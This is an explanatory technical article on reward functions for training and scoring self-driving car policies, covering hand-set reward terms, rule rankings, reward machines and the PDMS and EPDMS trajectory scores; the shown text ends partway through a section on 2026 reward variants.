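# Reward design for self-driving cars: rule-based and model-based scoring of trajectories

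## What does a reward function do for a self-driving car, and what are the two ways to build one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more common. In a self-driving car, the program is the policy, usually a neural network, which maps what the car observes to what it does. If the reward function has no term for red lights, the policy isn't trained to stop at them.

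Reward design means writing that formula, and designers can handle the safety part in two broad ways. They can list events, such as a collision or a metre of progress, and give each a value by hand. Or they can use a formal model of safe driving to calculate how much distance the car should keep at each moment, and reward the car for keeping it.

### One short drive

Suppose the ego vehicle, the car whose driving researchers are training or scoring, is heading for a traffic light at 10 metres per second. Once a second (often every tenth of a second in real systems), the policy receives an observation of the ego's speed, the positions of nearby cars and the colour of the light. The policy returns an action, here either "keep going" or "brake". The simulator moves the scene forward by one second, and the reward function gives a number.

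Suppose the reward is 1 point for every 10 metres travelled and minus 10 points for crossing on red. The light turns red after two seconds and stays red for three. Ignoring the time it takes to slow down, a car that stops collects 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 over six seconds, for a total of 3. A car that drives straight through collects 1, 1, −9, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of −4, so the reward favours stopping.

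That total is the return, and the sequence of states and actions behind it is the trajectory. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return as

G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where τ is the trajectory, sₜ the state at step t, aₜ the action, and R the reward function. Training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the drives the policy might produce. Now cut the red-light penalty from 10 to 2. Driving through earns 4, stopping still earns 3, and a perfectly good learning algorithm will produce a car that runs red lights. Even the penalty of 10 has a limit: in a drive of fixed length, the ego gains by running any light that would hold it for more than ten seconds.

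Many systems also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

After a batch of drives the algorithm updates the policy. In the common "actor-critic" set-up a second network, the critic, predicts the return still to come from each state, V(s). The algorithm then calculates how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted:

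Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic predicted 2 points from the stop line onward, and the ego vehicle received a reward of −9 and reached a state worth 3, the advantage Aₜ is −9 + 3 − 2 = −8 (ignoring discounting), and the update makes the policy less likely to keep going at red lights. The usual algorithm for this is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can shift the policy. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes PPO as the dominant choice among methods that do not learn a model of the environment.

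A drive lasts minutes or hours, and much of its value depends on whether the car reaches its destination, which is known only at the end. Knox and colleagues list this delay as one difficulty of designing rewards for driving. The algorithm has to determine which of thousands of earlier actions contributed to the outcome, and designers are tempted to help by adding rewards along the way.

### Where the driving happens

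A policy that learns from its collisions has to train where they do no harm, such as in a simulator. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of urban driving with its own digital towns, and much of the research still uses it. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and built a simulator in which the self-driving car can depart from the recording. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow a simple model that reacts to the self-driving car. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which uses the nuPlan recordings to score four-second plans.

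Two measures from CARLA turn up constantly. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. Driving score multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the car breaks rules or hits things. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of its public competition, give the factor as

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light, 0.25 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light scores 100/1.4, or about 71. If it hits a pedestrian instead, it scores 50.

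This formula dates from March 2025. CARLA replaced the old one, in which the penalty grew exponentially, because entrants had found they could score higher by stopping partway. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every fifth of the route. If each infraction cuts its score by 30 per cent under the old formula, the car has about 21 points after 60 per cent of the route but 17 at the finish. Under the new formula, if the infractions are running red lights, it has 27 points at the 60 per cent mark and 33 at the finish. CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions, and some older work, such as *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), reports driving scores under version 2.0.

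Researchers use a reward to train a driving policy and a metric to grade the finished policy. A driving score is strictly a metric, and its formula can be similar to the reward's or have little in common with it.

### A reward at each step, or one score for a whole plan

In the traffic-light example, the ego acts, receives a reward, observes the result and acts again. In NAVSIM, the planner sees the sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller then follows that trajectory at ten steps a second, and the benchmark scores the whole plan from 0 to 1 with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego does. A high PDMS is therefore evidence about a short plan in traffic that does not react, and, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out, it does not measure performance on a long drive in which others react.

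A trajectory score can also serve as a training reward. The action is then an entire plan, and the reward arrives once per plan. Some methods combine per-step and whole-plan scoring. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) adds up rewards over 32 steps of 0.1 seconds each, but replaces the whole sum with −5 if the ego collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area at any point.

### Four aims that pull against each other

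Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the driving terms of published rewards into four groups:

- **Safety:** penalties for collisions, and often for coming close to one.
- **Progress:** distance covered, speed, or arrival at the goal.
- **Comfort:** penalties for strong acceleration, for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and for rough steering.
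- **Traffic rules:** keeping to the lane, the speed limit and the right of way.

Any two of these can conflict. A parked car is very safe, and, as Abouelazm and colleagues observe, risk rises as soon as it starts moving. Emergency braking protects people outside the car but throws passengers against their seat belts. A penalty on hard braking, which two of the reviewed works include, can therefore discourage the action that prevents a crash. Safety can also override traffic rules. Jaeger and colleagues treat the speed limit as a constraint that the ego should normally respect but may break to avoid a collision.

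*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) gives a rough idea of what happens when a reward covers only one aim. With only safety terms, which here included lane and traffic-light rules, the trained policy scored 72.0 on the extended version of PDMS. Adding progress raised the score to 82.4, and then adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some of the gain is expected because the test score itself counts progress and comfort.

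There is no neutral way to weigh a minute saved against a jolt to the passenger. The system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves part of the choice to the passenger, with one reward for "fast" driving and another for "comfortable" driving. The fast reward has terms for car-following, traffic rules, speed and collisions, but none for comfort. Knox and colleagues point out that pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators also have a stake, and they expect the right balance to differ between regions.

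### Time-to-collision and headway

A collision penalty arrives too late to distinguish a near miss from a calm drive, so many rewards include a running measure of danger. The most widely used, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another, Schick (2023), in *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data*, gives

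TTC = (x_L − x_F − l) / (v_F − v_L)

where x is position, v is speed, L and F stand for the leading and following car, and l is the vehicle length. In words: the gap divided by the closing speed. Where two paths cross, *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses the later car's distance to the crossing point divided by its speed.

Time headway divides the same gap by the follower's speed alone:

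THW = (x_L − x_F − l) / v_F

Headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, though some authors use the word for the gap in metres. With a gap of 20 metres, a follower at 15 metres per second and a leader at 10, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds and the headway is 1.3 seconds.

The two measures can differ widely. If the leader speeds up to 15 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the cars never meet. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) sets TTC to infinity in such cases, so tailgating at matched speed counts as perfectly safe until the leader brakes. Headway is still 1.3 seconds, but it would also be 1.3 seconds if the leader were standing still and a crash really were 1.3 seconds away. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC in a reward because a low value points specifically to a situation that needs an immediate response, whereas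 cars often follow closely without incident. Regulators in several countries use headway, both to advise drivers and as a threshold for fines.

A designer who wants to penalise a short TTC has to choose a threshold, since neither formula provides one. The designer also has to choose whether the penalty below that threshold is constant or grows as TTC shrinks.

### The two families

In a **case-based reward**, designers list the events and conditions that matter and set the value of each by hand. A typical example is the reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), which adds points for distance along the lane and for speed, subtracts points for drifting from the lane centre, and ends with a bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

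A **safety-model reward** takes its safety term from a formal safety model, which is a set of explicit assumptions about road users used to derive safe distances and required responses. For example, a designer can use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye researchers published in 2017, to calculate the gap the self-driving car needs in case the car ahead brakes hard, and lower the reward whenever the actual gap is shorter.

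A TTC penalty also involves a calculation, but it belongs with the case-based rewards because the designer chooses the threshold. In a safety model, the threshold follows from stated assumptions about reaction times and braking, and it changes with the speeds of both cars. People still have to choose those assumptions and decide how much safety counts against progress and comfort, and both families usually set that weighting by hand. The safety-model family is much smaller. In 2024 Abouelazm and colleagues recommended RSS and a similar model from Nvidia as a basis for safety rewards, and knew of no leading reinforcement-learning system that had incorporated either one.

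The usual names for the families are confusing. Papers tend to call case-based rewards "rule-based", but a rule-based *planner* is a program that chooses manoeuvres by hand-written rules and may involve no learning. PDMS takes its name from one such planner. "Model-based" is even more confusing, because in model-based reinforcement learning the system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and uses the predictions in training or planning. That model describes traffic and contains no definition of safety. The driver in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* is model-based in this sense, but its reward is case-based.

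A learned reward model falls outside both families because neither a person nor a safety model sets its values. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes recorded expert driving and infers a reward function that would explain it. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe this method as an alternative to copying human drivers directly.

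## How is a driving reward set by hand, case by case?

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues collects the formulas that researchers have used in case-based rewards. Many of them fix a fault in a simpler formula, so we describe the simpler ones first, and then explain how designers combine the formulas into a single number.

### Safety terms

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty:

r_safety = x if there is a collision, 0 otherwise

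where x is a negative number that the designer picks. The number means nothing on its own. A penalty of 10 points is harsh if a metre of progress earns 0.01 points, and trivial if a metre earns 1. The formula also makes no distinction between nudging a parked car and hitting a pedestrian at full speed. Some designers therefore set a different x for pedestrians, vehicles and static objects. Others use the damage from the crash, which a simulator can report but which would be very hard to calculate on a real road.

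The ego vehicle's speed at the moment of impact is easier to obtain:

r_safety = −x(v² + 0.5)

Here x is positive and v is in metres per second. A collision at 2 m/s gets a penalty of 4.5x and one at 15 m/s gets 225.5x, about fifty times as much. The squared term grows with speed as kinetic energy does, and the 0.5 ensures that even the slowest contact is penalized. A policy that can no longer avoid a crash can now reduce its penalty by braking first. But the formula uses only the ego's own speed, so at 10 m/s, driving into a wall gets the same penalty as touching the bumper of a car moving away at 9 m/s.

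Neither formula penalises a near miss. A time-to-collision term does:

r_safety = f(TTC) if TTC < t, 0 otherwise

The threshold is t, and f is the penalty, such as a constant or 1/TTC. Suppose t is 4 seconds. A constant penalty is the same at 3.9 seconds as at 0.5, so slowing a little doesn't reduce it unless TTC rises back above the threshold. With 1/TTC, the penalty is 0.26 at 3.9 seconds and 2 at 0.5, so any increase in TTC reduces it. Neither version penalizes tailgating at matched speed, and one of the reviewed rewards also uses headway.

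The review recommends a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who is hit, together with a continuous term such as time to collision or headway. It found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a designer could copy into a reward. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, does not provide such a definition.

### Progress terms

A bonus for reaching the destination comes closest to what the passenger wants, but an untrained policy may never receive it. One reviewed work also gives rewards at 40 and 60 per cent of the way. Others subtract a small amount for every time step or for standing still.

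More often, designers reward the speed or the distance covered at each step. This gives the policy constant feedback, but a car driving away from its destination gets the same reward as one driving towards it. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal takes direction into account, but the right road may first lead away from the goal. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to reward distance travelled along the planned route. If sₜ is the car's position along that route at step t, the reward for the step is sₜ₊₁ − sₜ.

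A reward for distance along the route still increases with the car's speed. Some rewards therefore set a target speed and penalise any deviation from it, for example with −|v − v_target|. The target is usually the speed limit, which is too high in fog and makes a car lose points every second it waits properly in a queue. A target that adapts to traffic and weather would be better, but according to the review it would probably be difficult to calculate on real roads.

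A reward can also cause problems near the end of a drive. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward had no bonus for arriving. As the ego vehicle approached its destination, it had fewer steps left to collect reward, so the predicted return V(s) fell, and states close to the goal were valued less than states far from it. The researchers added a term that grows with the distance covered.

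### Comfort and traffic-rule terms

Most comfort terms penalise strong acceleration and braking, but these can miss abrupt changes in force. Passengers notice when a driver pumps the brake pedal, even if the driver never brakes hard. A penalty on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, deals with this. Some rewards penalise large steering angles, which also penalises ordinary tight corners. Others penalise counter-steering, which is closer to the weaving that passengers dislike. Nine of the reviewed works have no comfort term. An industry standard for comfort exists, but it measures vibration in the spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, which are not available to a reward function.

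How a traffic-rule penalty is calculated matters most once the car has broken the rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If any speeding scores 1 and none scores 0, slowing down doesn't reduce the penalty for a car already over the limit. The paper suggests counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. The yes-or-no penalty scores 1 both for driving at 50 km/h for two seconds and for driving at 90 km/h for a minute. Counting seconds scores them 2 and 60, and multiplying by the largest excess scores them 10 and 2,700.

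A reward function can also add points for obeying traffic rules. The system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* gives a moderate reward for a correct stop at a red light or a pedestrian crossing. It subtracts the same amount for an unnecessary stop, so that the car doesn't become too cautious. Its designers found these values by trial and error.

### Adding the terms up

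Most of the reviewed works simply add their terms:

r = r_safety + r_progress + r_comfort + r_rules

Nothing in this sum gives safety priority. The units decide instead, and measuring progress in centimetres rather than metres makes it a hundred times more important. A weighted sum at least makes the choice visible:

r = w₁r_safety + w₂r_progress + w₃r_comfort + w₄r_rules

Designers often tune the weights by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for doing so, and point out that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists alternatives, including automatic parameter search and inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing power and varied recordings of expert driving.

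*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives equal weight to every traffic rule that applies in a scene, instead of choosing a weight for each. The reward for a candidate action is its average score on those rules, plus a bonus of at most 0.05 for the share of rules it satisfies, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. A rule's weight therefore depends on how many rules apply, so it counts for half of the average when two apply and a tenth when ten do.

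*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance* uses a separate training phase for each traffic rule, so its designers don't have to set weights beforehand. But this doesn't determine which rule should take priority when two conflict.

Some designers switch between formulas instead. In the passenger-directed system, for example, a stop command selects a third reward, separate from the ones for fast and comfortable driving. This works for a handful of conditions. According to the review, it probably can't scale to real traffic, where there are many more conditions and an expert has to write a formula for each.

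### Ranking the rules instead

In a lexicographic order, the designer ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. Two plans are compared on the top objective first, and on the next only if they tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same.

This can change which plan wins. Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly and the self-driving car has two plans left. The designer has ranked three rules from most to least important and given each a weight: don't collide (5), don't cross the solid line (3), and don't brake hard (3).

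| Plan | Collides (5) | Crosses line (3) | Brakes hard (3) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently, stay in lane | yes | no | no | 5 |
| Brake hard, swerve over the line | no | yes | yes | 6 |

The weighted sum selects the collision, while the strict ranking selects the swerve because that plan is better on the top rule, so the other rules aren't considered. The designer could raise the collision weight to 7, but adding a fourth rule with a weight of 3 could make the weighted sum select the collision again.

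*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that always reproduce the ranking. The reward for satisfying a rule has to exceed the combined rewards for all the rules below it. The paper therefore gives rule i of N a reward of aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹, with a slightly above 2, plus a small term that breaks ties. For three rules and a = 2.01, the rewards are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The swerve earns 8.12 for avoiding the collision, which is more than the 6.05 the gentle plan earns for satisfying the two lesser rules.

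With ten rules, the top reward is about 1,076. The proof also applies to whole trajectories, in which each rule counts once. If a reward instead used the same numbers at every time step, five steps of hard braking would subtract 10.05 points, more than one step of collision would.

A strict ranking can't make two objectives equally important, and the lexicographic learning system in the 2024 review needed a hand-tuned threshold for each of its four goals. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a looser structure called a **rulebook**. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates some requirement, and the designer ranks only those pairs of rules whose priority is clear. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less.

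Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane. One trajectory stops behind the obstacle, a second passes close to it within the lane, and a third leaves more clearance by crossing the lane boundary. The rule "Don't get blocked" ranks highest, so both passing trajectories are better than stopping. If the designer has not ranked lane-keeping against clearance, neither passing trajectory is better than the other and the planner may use either. A later version of the rulebook can add that ranking. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds its own priorities.

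### Training a policy on a rulebook

A rulebook orders trajectories by preference, but most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a numerical reward. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to convert one into the other in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator in which an object blocks the ego vehicle's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. German law normally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it when the lane is blocked, and the policy had to learn that exception.

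Avoiding collisions ranked highest in their rulebook, with staying in the lane and staying on the road together below it. Qin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, the master's thesis behind the work, gives the rulebook part of the reward in detail. In simplified form it is

r_rulebook = c·r_collision + ρ(r_lane·l·d + r_road·l)

Each r is −1 if the car breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, c scales the collision penalty, l is the distance travelled in the step, and d is the car's sideways offset. The coefficient ρ is normally 1 but drops to 0.1 within 10 metres of the obstacle. Driving 10 metres at an offset of 3.5 metres therefore reduces the reward by 35 points on ordinary road and by 3.5 points beside the obstacle. A separate part of the reward gives 60 points for finishing the route in the right lane.

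The researchers compared this with the same reward with ρ fixed at 1. They also compared policies that issue steering and acceleration commands with policies that choose a short trajectory for a controller to follow. The policies that issued commands directly could not handle the scenarios, and the rulebook made no clear difference. The policies that chose trajectories did much better, and adding the rulebook improved their results further, though their success rate stayed below 100 per cent. In most failures, the car moved back into its lane too early.

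So the form of the action mattered more than the reward. The ranking also played a modest part, because the reward was still a weighted sum and the rulebook only lowered some of the weights near an obstacle. The simulator supplied the obstacle's position. Qin lists hand-tuned coefficients, larger sets of rules and higher speeds as unsolved problems.

The same group later stopped adding the terms together. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a separate return for each of five objectives, in order of priority: safety, risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. To choose an action, their algorithm compares all the actions on safety, discards those that are clearly worse, compares the rest on risk, and continues down the list.

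Predicted returns are noisy, and under a strict ranking even a negligible gain in clearance outweighs any amount of progress, so the car might never leave the junction. The algorithm therefore treats two actions as equal when their predicted returns differ by no more than a set tolerance.

The researchers tested the policies in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, a policy trained on a weighted sum of the same terms succeeded in 43 per cent of runs and collided in 54 per cent. With the ranking, success rose to 64 per cent and collisions fell to 35 per cent. A larger network trained on the weighted sum reached 50 per cent success, so extra capacity explains only part of the gain. This is better evidence for ranking than the 2024 experiment, but a car that crashes in about a third of its runs is far from ready for the road. The method is also sensitive to its tolerance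 setting. When the researchers doubled the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4, success fell back to 46 per cent.

### Reward machines

A car rolls through a junction at 5 metres per second. If the reward depends only on the present moment, it will be the same whether or not the car stopped at the stop sign a few seconds earlier. A **reward machine** keeps track of such things. It is a finite-state machine, meaning a small set of states with rules for moving between them, and it runs alongside the drive. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define it by four parts:

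⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is the set of states and u₀ is the starting state. At each time step, the machine receives a list of the statements that are now true, such as "the car has stopped at the line". The function δᵤ determines the next state, and δᵣ determines the reward for that transition. In this system, the policy also receives the machine's state as an input. Without it, the policy would get different rewards for situations it could not distinguish.

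*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example with ordinary and priority roads. While the car obeys the rules at intersections, the reward machine moves among three states. If the car stops where it should not, the machine moves to a fourth. The car earns 1 point for reaching the destination while the machine is in one of the first three states, and 0 for every other move.

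Abouelazm and colleagues suggested in their 2024 review that each state in a state machine could represent a driving situation, such as merging or turning, with its own reward. They warned that designers could easily over-engineer such a machine. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, built one for motorways with four states, covering lane keeping and lane changing, each with safe or unsafe gaps. The reward is the self-driving car's speed divided by a target speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe ones. With a target of 10 metres per second, a car driving at 8 gets 0.8 points per step if its gaps are safe and nothing if they aren't, so extra speed can't make up for an unsafe gap within the same step. The target drops to the speed of the car ahead when that car is close and any gap is unsafe.

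In simulated two-lane traffic where other cars sometimes forced their way into the ego's lane, the system completed 92.9 per cent of drives without a collision, compared with 87.1 per cent without the reward machine. Removing the component that blocks unsafe actions before the car carries them out had a much larger effect, lowering the figure to 38.8 per cent. The reward machine's four states depend only on the current situation, so a few if-statements would produce the same reward. Because a formal safe-distance calculation determines which gaps are safe, this reward is partly a safety-model reward.

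Reward machines don't remove the need for weights either. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several machines at once and combine their rewards in a weighted sum.

### Cost, readability and new cases

Hand-set rewards have the advantage of being quick to compute, because a collision signal, a speed and a position along the route take only a few operations to process. This matters when the computer has to repeat the calculation at every step, and Yan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps.

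Hand-set rewards are also readable, since anyone can look up the penalty for running a red light and argue that it should be larger. The separate terms are easier to read than their total, however, and Veer and colleagues consider weighted sums harder to interpret and diagnose than ranked rules.

Finally, a designer who discovers a missing case can add it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, traced some of their policies' failures to the lack of any incentive to stop at stop signs. A penalty for driving past one without stopping is easy to write, but in a weighted sum, a new term can upset trade-offs the designer has already tuned. Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook avoids this if the new rule ranks below all the existing ones, but that could put stop signs below ride comfort, which few designers would want.

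## How do current systems score a whole planned trajectory?

Current systems usually score a whole plan with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark, or with its extended version, EPDMS. The score is named after a rule-based planner that used the formula to choose among its own candidate plans. Researchers now also use the score to train policies.

### The PDMS formula

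NAVSIM's simulation of a plan produces a list of 41 states, a tenth of a second apart, as *FlowR2A* (2026) explains. The scoring program compares these states with a map and with the recorded positions of other road users, and combines five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the ego vehicle hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the ego is standing still.
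- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if the ego leaves the road.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based reference planner found it could cover safely. It can't exceed 1.
- **TTC** is 0 if the time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any step, and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

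NC (no at-fault collisions) and DAC (drivable area compliance) multiply the rest of the score, so hitting a pedestrian reduces the whole score to 0, however good the rest of the plan is. A weighted sum would need a very large penalty to get the same effect.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the rule-based planner and a 2023 nuPlan competition. *NAVSIM* describes them as reasonable and reports that the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM competition would have kept their places under equal weights.

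Suppose the reference planner could cover 40 metres in a certain scene. Three plans would score as follows:

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but slow (20 m) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Too close to the car ahead (40 m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Hits another car (40 m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The order is sensible, but the formula produces some odd scores. A car that stays parked for the whole four seconds scores 0.58, the same as the car that drives too close. An ego that must brake hard to restore a safe gap loses the comfort points. If it then covers 12 metres, it scores 0.54, less than if it had stayed too close. Braking hard scores higher only if the ego covers more than 16 metres.

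The benchmark calculates PDMS for each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* warns against reconstructing the total from average sub-scores. If one plan is perfect and another is the colliding plan from the table, the average PDMS is 0.5, but applying the formula to the average sub-scores gives 0.40.

### What EPDMS adds

The second version of NAVSIM has two more gates and two more weighted terms. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes the extended score as

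EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines the new parts. DDC (driving direction compliance) falls to 0.5 or 0 for driving the wrong way, and TL is 0 for a traffic-light violation. LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the ego vehicle drives too far from the lane centre for too long, except at junctions, where the benchmark doesn't apply this test. EC (extended comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk differs too much between plans made at successive moments.

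If the three plans above pass all the new tests, they score 0.84, 0.69 and 0. The plan that drives too close gains more than the slow one because TTC's share of the weighted average falls from 42 to 31 per cent.

EPDMS also has a filter that gives a plan full marks on any test that the human driver in the recording failed in the same scene (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). A planner loses no points for leaving the lane centre to pass a row of parked vans if the human did so too. But it also loses no points if it stays out of its lane for much longer than the human did. An early version of the program handled the filter differently, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction separately.

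The benchmark scores navhard, a harder set of scenes, in two stages. After scoring the first plan, it shows the planner synthetic images of how the scene might look about four seconds later, from several positions. The planner makes a new plan from each position. The benchmark averages the new scores, giving more weight to positions near the end of the first plan, and multiplies the average by the first score. A planner that scores 0.9 on the first plan and averages 0.6 on the new ones gets 0.54. One version of ZTRS, the planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, scores 85.3 out of 100 on the ordinary test scenes and 43.4 on navhard.

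### Choosing among candidate plans

A planner can generate many trajectories and drive the one with the highest score. But it can't calculate PDMS in a moving car, because the formula depends on where everyone else will be over the next four seconds. A neural network therefore has to estimate the sub-scores from the camera images. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition and ZTRS both work this way. ZTRS uses a fixed list of 16,384 trajectories, which its designers obtained by grouping similar recorded drives. For each trajectory, the network estimates the sub-scores and the probability that the trajectory is the right choice. The planner then picks the trajectory with the highest weighted average of these estimates.

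Scoring trajectories more accurately could improve planning a lot. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had an existing planner produce four plans per scene. The planner's normal PDMS was 90.3. Choosing the plan with the highest true PDMS raised this to 93.0, but choosing with a learned scorer raised it only to 90.5. Even a perfect scorer can't help if all the candidates are poor, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

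### Training on the score with GRPO

In training, the recording supplies the future, so the program can calculate the true score and use it as a reward. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which driving researchers took over from the training of language models. It works in four steps:

1. The policy generates several trajectories for the same scene. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, use eight.
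2. The simulator gives each trajectory a score Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm calculates how far each score lies above or below the group average, in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).
4. The update makes trajectories with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. The algorithm limits each update as PPO does, and a further penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself.

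The group average replaces the critic network that PPO needs. Suppose the group contains the three plans from the first table and a fourth with a PDMS of 0.96, which makes the average 0.58. The best plan gets an advantage of about +1.0, the slow one +0.6 and the colliding one −1.6. The plan that drives too close gets 0, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely. If the other three plans had all ended in collisions, the plan that drives too close would have got +1.7, and the policy would have learned to drive too close.

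If all the plans in a group score the same, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues say this is especially common in driving. In routine scenes all the plans tend to be good, and in very hard ones they may all collide and score 0.

ZTRS uses precomputed scores for every candidate trajectory instead of sampling. EPDMS is calculated in advance for all 16,384 trajectories in every training scene, and each update adjusts the probability of every trajectory. This was steadier than GRPO in early training. Two complete training runs with REINFORCE, an older sampling method, ended at 75.0 and 72.6, compared with 85.3 and 85.5 for the exhaustive method. However, the policy can only choose from a fixed list.

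When the researchers added progress and then comfort to a safety-only reward, the sub-scores changed along with the total:

| Terms in the reward | EPDMS | Progress | No collision | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 72.0 | 63.3 | 98.6 | 24.5 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 83.8 | 98.4 | 49.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 84.1 | 97.8 | 77.2 |

The safety-only policy drove very unevenly, and adding only a reward for progress made it twice as likely to pass the extended comfort test. The collision score fell slightly with each added reward, so the policy with the best total score also lost the most points to collisions.

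Several very different trajectories can score well in the same scene, so a planner that scores plans one at a time may keep switching between them and make the car lurch. To prevent this, ZTRS subtracts 0.2 from the reward when a plan differs too sharply from the previous one, a penalty included in the comfort row. Without this penalty, extended comfort was 53.8 and EPDMS was 84.2.

### New versions of the reward in 2026

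Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, changed how safety and progress combine. Their reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·P

F is 1 if the plan passes the collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision (TTC) tests, and 0 otherwise. P is the progress sub-score. S is a continuous safety score between 0 and 1, calculated from the smallest margins to obstacles, the road edge and the TTC limit, and from how late the first violation occurs.

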